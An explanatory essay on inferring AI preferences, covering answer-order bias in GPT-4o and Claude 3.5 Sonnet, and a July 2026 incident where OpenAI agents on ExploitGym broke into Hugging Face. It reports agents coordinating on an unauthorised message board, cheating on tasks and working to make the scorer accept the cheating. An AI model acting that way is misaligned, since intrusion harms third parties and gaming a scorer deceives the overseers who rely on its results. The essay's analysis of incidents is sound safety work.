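When a model has no firm preference between two options, their order affects its answer. In such cases GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome had that label. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to choose. When they averaged over both orders, so that such answers counted as an even split, the fitted utilities predicted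 the models' choices much better.

The same answers are also consistent with a constraint. GPT-4o might answer "A" out of habit unless its preference is strong enough to override the habit. An engineer could test this by adding a third option, "no preference". If the model is using "A" to express indifference, it should choose the new option, while a model with the habit might keep answering "A".

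GPT-4o's answers might also reflect a gap in its preferences rather than indifference. Someone who is indifferent between $3,000 and a car will take the money if the offer rises to $3,100. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would have a gap in its preferences, like the machine with the staples. Averaging the answers from both orders would record that gap as a tie, because the fitted model places every outcome on one scale. So the good fit doesn't refute Thornley's suggestion that a capable agent might have incomplete preferences and keep them.

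The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each question, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues studied. A model's average choices can fit a consistent ranking even if its individual answers vary a lot, especially on long and difficult tasks.

### A motive for the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to work out a motive from behaviour on a much larger scale. OpenAI had AI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the tasks.

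METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined the incident together. Their investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reached a different conclusion. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 took part in the attack. On this reconstruction, their motive was to understand how the program that scored their work operated.

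The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on all the tasks within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheating. Agents that wanted solutions would have had little left to look for after four hours, but agents that wanted to pass off their cheating as real success still had to learn how the scorer would judge it.

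The investigators could also read the agents' messages and written reasoning, as well as study their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* includes the reasoning of an agent that refused to take part because it judged that another agent's actions were malicious. Written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to motive, however, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. One reader of the report also criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms of access.

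If the reconstruction is right, hundreds of these agents worked for days towards the same unintended end, unlike the hot mess that Hägele and colleagues expect from capable systems on long tasks. But the agents were in contact with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared goal than 700 independent decisions would be. Hägele and colleagues had also written that their results made one danger relatively more important, namely reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended work.

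The agents' preference for understanding the scorer was presumably instrumental, and the terminal preference behind it is harder to identify. They may have wanted high scores for their own sake, a strange preference acquired in training. Or they may have wanted to do what OpenAI had asked and wrongly believed that anything the scorer accepted would count. The agent that refused is some evidence against the second explanation, because it recognised that something was wrong, but the other agents may have had different information.

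Examining how OpenAI trained the agents could help decide between these explanations. If training had often rewarded them for fooling a scorer, a preference for high scores would be more plausible. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, including how training and deployment produced those motives.
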